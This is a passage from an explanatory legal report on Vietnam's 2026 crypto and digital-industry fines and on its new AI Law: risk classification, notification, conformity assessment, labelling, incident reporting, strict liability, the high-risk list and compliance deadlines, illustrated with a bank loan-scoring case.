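In the pilot, Vietnamese companies can issue new crypto assets only to foreign investors, and these must be backed by real assets other than securities or currency. Vietnamese residents can trade other crypto assets through licensed platforms. Starting six months after the ministry licenses the first provider, residents may trade only through licensed platforms.

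The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 284/2026/ND-CP* (2026) sets the penalties. *Administrative sanctions against violations in crypto assets* (Huong Giang, 2026) reports that the decree took effect on 1 September 2026 and will last as long as the resolution. The maximum fine is VND 200 million (about $7,600) for organisations and half that for individuals. An organisation that runs or advertises crypto services without a licence is fined VND 180 million to 200 million. A provider that mixes customers' assets with its own is fined VND 100 million to 150 million.

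An individual resident who trades outside the licensed platforms faces a fine of VND 15 million to 25 million (roughly $570 to $950). The fine for trading an asset reserved for foreigners is more than twice as large. These fines could well deter a small investor, but the maximum fine is only 0.002 per cent of the capital required of a licensed provider.

The decree's other sanctions matter far more for companies. The authorities can suspend a provider's services for up to six months, confiscate an unlicensed operator's equipment and order it to surrender its profits and remove its website. An issuer that sells to the wrong investors must cancel the offering and refund everyone. The decree also covers foreign organisations, although collecting a fine from an overseas exchange with no office in Vietnam would be difficult.

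### Fines across the digital technology industry

For most of 2026 the DTI Law's other duties had no dedicated penalties. The Government introduced them on 4 November with Decree 401/2026, under which fines are again capped at VND 200 million for organisations and half that for individuals. The decree takes effect on 22 December 2026, according to Thái Hà's *Tất cả người dân trên cả nước chú ý quy định* (2026), Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) and Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). Lecourrier.vn's *Amendes jusqu’à 200 millions de dôngs dans le secteur des technologies numériques* (2026) gives 22 November, which is probably a mistake, since Vietnamese decrees normally take effect at least 45 days after signature.

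The offences that Thái Hà and Lecourrier.vn list correspond closely to the DTI Law's prohibitions in Article 12 and its reporting duty in Article 35.

| Conduct | Related provision of the DTI Law | Fine for an organisation (VND million) |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to supply or update information for the industry database | Article 35 | 10–60 |
| Obstructing lawful digital technology work, or knowingly supporting banned acts | Article 12.5 | 90–140 |
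| Using digital products or services for banned acts | Article 12.3 | 140–170 |
| Exploiting the industry to harm national interests, security, rights, health or life | Article 12.1 | 170–200 |
| Cheating to get incentives for large projects on key products or AI data centres | Article 12.4 | 150–200 |
| Cheating to get start-up support | Article 12.4 | 90–140 |

The database fine will probably affect the most companies, because companies across the industry must report every quarter. According to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026), the fine covers failures to connect and share data as well as missing or outdated information. The fines for cheating seem too small to deter large frauds, since a false application for a large data centre could bring in public money worth thousands of times the maximum fine. The deterrent therefore has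 to be criminal prosecution, which the decree leaves open for serious cases.

None of these offences is specific to building, supplying or using AI systems. The only one that mentions AI is cheating to get incentives for AI data centres, which concerns the application for incentives, not the AI's behaviour. The general offences can still apply to some AI conduct. AI developers have to report to the database like other digital companies, and someone who used a voice-cloning service for a banned act could face the fine for misusing digital products. But Lecourrier.vn notes that this fine applies only where no specialised law covers the conduct, and fraud with a cloned voice is already a crime. A company whose chatbot passes for a person would not commit any listed offence merely by leaving out the notice.

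## Why was the AI chapter repealed, and what replaced it?

On 10 December 2025, six months after passing the DTI Law, the National Assembly passed a separate Law on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Law), with 429 of 434 deputies in favour. The AI Law repealed the AI chapter from 1 March 2026 and introduced a system of risk classes, notifications and checks.

### Reasons and drafting

Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, in *First-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence approved* (2025), said the law aims to balance risk control with innovation, follow international practice, and build up domestic computing power, data and research. These are reasons to have an AI law, but they do not explain why the Assembly replaced rules that had not yet taken effect. Most likely, five articles in an industrial statute were too few to cover everything the ministry now wanted, including a national AI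 fund, state computing infrastructure, liability rules and pre-launch checks. The EU AI Act offered a ready model for the checks, and Rajah & Tann Asia notes that Vietnam's AI Law takes many concepts from the EU act.

Hùng presented the new bill a year after arguing that the law should keep to general principles on such a new technology. The National Assembly's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) had reached version 2.0 by 6 October and version 5.0 by 10 October, and the vote came two months later. The DTI Law had taken almost a year from public consultation to vote.

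The bill's reach over foreign companies shrank as it was revised. Version 2.0 covered foreign organisations whose AI work affected the market or users in Vietnam, wherever that work was done, and required foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative. Version 5.0 still covered activities that affected users in Vietnam. The final law covers foreigners who take part in AI activities "in Vietnam", and they need a local office or representative only for high-risk systems that an outside body must certify. For other high-risk systems, a legal contact point is enough. The final law probably still covers an American company that serves Vietnamese users over the internet, but the drafts made this clearer.

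### What the repeal removed and what it left

Article 33 of the Vietnamese text, Vietnam's National Assembly's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), repeals five parts of the DTI Law:

- Article 3.9, the definition of AI systems;
- Article 4.7, the promise of the "highest preferential policies" for AI;
- Article 12.6, the ban on harmful uses of AI;
- point đ of Article 34.2, an item in the national industry database; and
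- Chapter IV, the AI chapter itself.

*Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the English translation on the Government's news portal (VGP), mistakenly has "Point d" in the fourth item. The Vietnamese has "đ", which the translation prints as "dd" elsewhere. Anyone relying on the English would strike out the wrong part of the database. Point đ is presumably the entry on regulated AI systems and marked products, since those categories were removed with the chapter.

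The DTI Law's scope clause still includes AI, and AI developers and data centres keep their incentives. Article 28 still offers support for "AI systems", although the DTI Law no longer defines them. The AI Law's definition presumably applies instead. It is similar to the repealed one but does not call AI a digital product. Article 20 of the AI Law keeps the promise of the highest incentives.

Some published guides are out of date. The law firm Morrison Foerster's list of Vietnamese technology laws includes Decree 142 of April 2026 but still describes the DTI Law as containing "sector-specific frameworks for semiconductors and AI". The semiconductor part is correct, but the AI framework has not applied since 1 March 2026.

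### Classify, notify, assess

Under the AI Law, the provider classifies each system before putting it into use. Article 9 sets out three classes:

- A high-risk system could cause significant harm to life, health, lawful rights and interests, public or national interests, or national security.
- A medium-risk system could confuse, influence or manipulate users because they do not realise that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content.
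- A low-risk system is any other system.

Most customer-service chatbots and image generators are probably medium-risk. The Government set out the detailed rules in Decree 142/2026, which took effect on 1 May 2026, two months after the law. According to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026), the decree treats a system as high-risk only if it is on a list issued by the Prime Minister. Another law-firm summary, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), describes exclusions from the high-risk and medium-risk classes for certain internal tools, office software, technical editing, back-end processing, and AI in games, films and art.

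index.vn explains in *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low* that the decree classifies complete systems and treats a model only as a component of one. A company that licenses only a language model to other businesses therefore has nothing to classify, but a business that builds a chatbot on that model has to classify the chatbot.

The provider of a medium-risk or high-risk system next compiles a dossier on the system's purpose, users, main input data and risk controls, and notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal. The provider does not have to wait for approval, because the portal is designed to issue an identification code automatically. If inspectors later find that the classification was wrong or dishonest, they can demand a new one or suspend the system. Deployers may rely on the provider's classification, but they must work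 with the provider to reclassify the system if they change it in a way that raises its risk.

A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment before use, and again after any significant change. The Prime Minister's list shows which systems need a certificate from an outside body. For the rest, the provider can assess the system itself or hire an assessor. The assessment covers the provider's duties under Article 14, including risk management, data quality, technical records, logs, and a design that lets people monitor the system and intervene. Providers must explain in general terms what the system does to officials, users and affected people, but need not reveal its source code or parameters. Deployers must keep the system within the purpose for which it was classified and make sure people can intervene.

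### Bans, labels and incident reports

Article 7 is more specific than the ban it replaced. It prohibits deliberate, systematic deception with simulated people or events that causes serious harm, the exploitation of children and other vulnerable people, and fake content that could seriously endanger national security or public order. It also prohibits disabling human oversight and removing required labels. Like the earlier ban, it does not list monitoring employees' emotions.

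Article 7.3 bans the use of data to train AI in breach of intellectual property law, which is closer to what copyright owners had asked for in 2024. Whether training on protected works is a breach still depends on intellectual property law.

Providers must design systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks, such as metadata or digital signatures, on AI-made audio, images and video. Deployers must give notice when they publish AI-made content, including text, that could be misleading about real events or people. They must also put a recognisable label on audio, images and video that imitate real people or recreate real events, though films and artworks can display the label in a way that does not spoil the work.

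When a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, and deployers and users must record and report the incident. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, Decree 142 requires a first report within 72 hours for urgent incidents and five working days for other serious ones, with a follow-up within 15 days. VCI Legal gives 72 hours for all serious incidents. Tilleke & Gibbins's account seems more likely to be correct, because MLex reported in *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) that the final text gave companies more time.

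### Compensation without fault

If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone has followed the rules, Article 29 makes the deployer compensate the victim. The only exceptions are damage that the victim caused entirely and intentionally, and damage caused by force majeure or emergencies. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes this as strict liability "even when the provider is fully compliant", which could wrongly suggest that the provider pays.

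VGP's translation is also misleading about reimbursement. In English, the deployer may ask the provider or developer for reimbursement "subject to any agreement between the parties", which implies that it has that right by default. The Vietnamese words are *nếu có thỏa thuận*, "if there is an agreement". A hospital or bank that signs a supplier's standard contract without a reimbursement clause may therefore have to bear the whole loss, even though the supplier knows far more about how the system can fail. The law encourages liability insurance but does not require it.

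### How the two laws compare

| Matter | DTI Law's AI provisions | AI Law |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | High-risk systems and systems with significant impacts | High, medium and low risk |
| Information for the state | Quarterly reports to the industry database | Notification before use for medium and high risk |
| Check before launch | None | Conformity assessment for high risk |
| Marks on AI-made content | Products on a ministerial list | Audio, images and video, with visible labels for imitations of real people and events |
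| Serious incidents | No specific duty | Duty to respond and report |
| Damage without fault | No specific rule | Deployer of a high-risk system pays |

The AI Law has no equivalent of the earlier category of AI systems with significant impacts. The number of users is now one of several criteria for determining a system's risk class, and there is no separate class for large multi-purpose systems. A general assistant such as ChatGPT would most likely be medium-risk, with mainly transparency duties. Little was lost in practice, but Vietnam now has no special rules for the most capable models. These models can help with tasks as different as homework and cyberattacks, and their risks are not confined to one sector.

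### The 46 high-risk systems

Vietnam's Prime Minister issued the list on 30 June 2026 in *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and it took effect on 15 August.

| Sector | Systems on the list | Needing outside certification |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 3 | 0 |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | 4 |
| Healthcare | 2 | 1 |
| Banking | 2 | 0 |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | 1 |
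| Transport | 31 | 0 |

More than half of the entries on the high-risk list concern aviation, including systems that assign boarding gates. The list omits recruitment, and its healthcare entries cover only surgical systems and robots. Software that reads X-rays or filters job applications is therefore not classed as high-risk, whatever harm its mistakes might cause. The balance probably reflects how much detail each ministry supplied more than where AI does the most harm.

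The choice of systems that need certification is also surprising. A system that infers people's religion for administrative purposes needs a certificate from an outside body, but providers can do their own assessment of a system that keeps aircraft apart. This may be because aviation law has its own safety checks.

Many entries apply only if no person reviews or approves the system's output. This condition resembles the DTI Law's exclusion for AI that supports people and has the same weakness. The list is still a clear improvement for companies, which can now look up their product instead of guessing what "serious" harm means.

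### The loan-scoring system under the new rules

The list covers AI that scores borrowers and decides on credit, but only if the system makes the final decision, the bank acts on it without independent approval by a credit officer, and the loan reaches a threshold set by the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank.

As long as the bank's loan officer decides whether to lend, the system is therefore probably not high-risk. The word "independent" limits this exception a little, because an officer who accepts every score without looking at the file is hardly approving loans independently. But the decision does not define the word, and the bank will argue that any officer's signature counts as independent approval.

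When the system decides alone, whether it counts as high-risk depends on the size of the loan. *Vietnam considers $3,800 cap on AI-approved banking transactions* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) describes a draft circular under which automatic approval at an ordinary bank would be high-risk for loans from VND 50 million to just under VND 400 million (about $1,900 to $15,200). Larger loans would apparently need a person's approval. An automatic decision on a loan of VND 30 million would not be high-risk, so the people who borrow least, often the poorest, would have the least protection. The thresholds were still a draft in August 2026, and the third condition remains undefined until the State Bank issues them.

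If the thresholds take effect as drafted and the bank automates loans of VND 100 million, removing the officer would raise the system's risk, so the bank would have to work with the software company to reclassify it. The company would then prepare the dossier, notify the ministry and carry out the conformity assessment, which it can do itself. The bank would have to monitor the system and make sure staff can step in.

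A refused applicant can get a general description of how the system works, but the AI Law gives no right to an explanation of the individual decision or to a human review. The State Bank's draft would go further by letting customers complain about AI-based decisions and requiring banks to assign staff to handle the complaints, VietnamPlus reports in *Central bank moves to tighten AI use in banking*. If a faulty refusal caused a measurable loss, such as higher interest on a loan elsewhere, the applicant could also claim compensation from the bank without proving fault.

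### Deadlines for existing systems

The AI Law gives systems that were already running on 1 March 2026 extra time to comply. Those in healthcare, education and finance have 18 months, until 1 September 2027, and all others have 12 months, until 1 March 2027.

Decision 33 keeps both compliance deadlines but now applies them to any system on its list that was in operation before 15 August 2026. A listed system that starts within six months after that date must comply before 1 March 2027, whatever its sector. A bank that launched an automatic lending system on 14 August 2026 therefore has six months longer to comply than one that launched the next day.

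The rule for new systems is also hard to reconcile with the AI Law, which makes a successful conformity assessment a condition of use. Decision 33 seems to let companies start before they finish the paperwork. The AI Law has higher legal force, so a cautious provider would complete the assessment before launch.

The labelling duties applied to new AI systems from 1 May 2026. Systems running before March have longer to comply, because Article 35 of the AI Law postpones the law's obligations for them without excepting labels, and a decree cannot shorten a period that a law has granted. VCI Legal's statement that the duties came with no grace period is therefore right only for new systems.

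### Cost, discretion and unfinished rules

Cost is the easiest concern for the Government to address. Small and medium-sized companies and innovative start-ups can get free document templates and self-assessment tools, help with assessment costs, and vouchers for computing power and data. Decree 142 also lets providers reuse a data protection assessment instead of preparing a separate risk dossier. Companies can test AI under relaxed rules, and the authorities may accept the results as a conformity assessment. The vouchers and funding depend on how much money the new national AI fund receives.

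Officials' discretion is a harder problem. Authorities can suspend an existing system during the grace period if they decide it could cause serious damage, and the law does not define how great the danger must be. Inspectors can demand training data and logs. The law requires them to keep their requests necessary and proportionate and to protect business secrets, but it creates no independent regulator to check that they do. The Prime Minister can also change the list without going back to the Assembly. That lets the Government quickly correct the gaps in recruitment and healthcare, but a company's duties can also change quickly.

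Lao Dong's *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation* reported calls for clearer guidance on labelling and liability. Trần Văn Sơn, of the ministry's National Institute of Digital Technology and Digital Transformation, defended the law's reliance on self-assessment and later inspection as a balance between control and innovation. This approach saves companies from waiting for permits, but inspection works only if officials know which systems exist. Tilleke & Gibbins reported in June 2026 that the notification portal had not opened and that the ministry had announced no formal alternative. In May, VCI Legal could not tell which organisations were licensed to assess high-risk systems.

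The AI Law also took effect without a national ethics framework or specific fines. A Government plan from March 2026, which VOV reported in *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund*, promised the framework during the year. It will be voluntary for companies, but state agencies must comply with it when they use AI. The plan also included two decrees, one to implement the law and one on the AI fund, but none on fines. Decree 401/2026, on penalties in the digital technology industry, does not set fines for AI violations either. It is unclear whether the Government has since issued a decree on AI fines, or whether the minister has issued the ethics framework. Without specific fines, the authorities' main way to act against a provider that ignores the AI Law is to suspend its system, which is too drastic for a minor violation such as a missing label.
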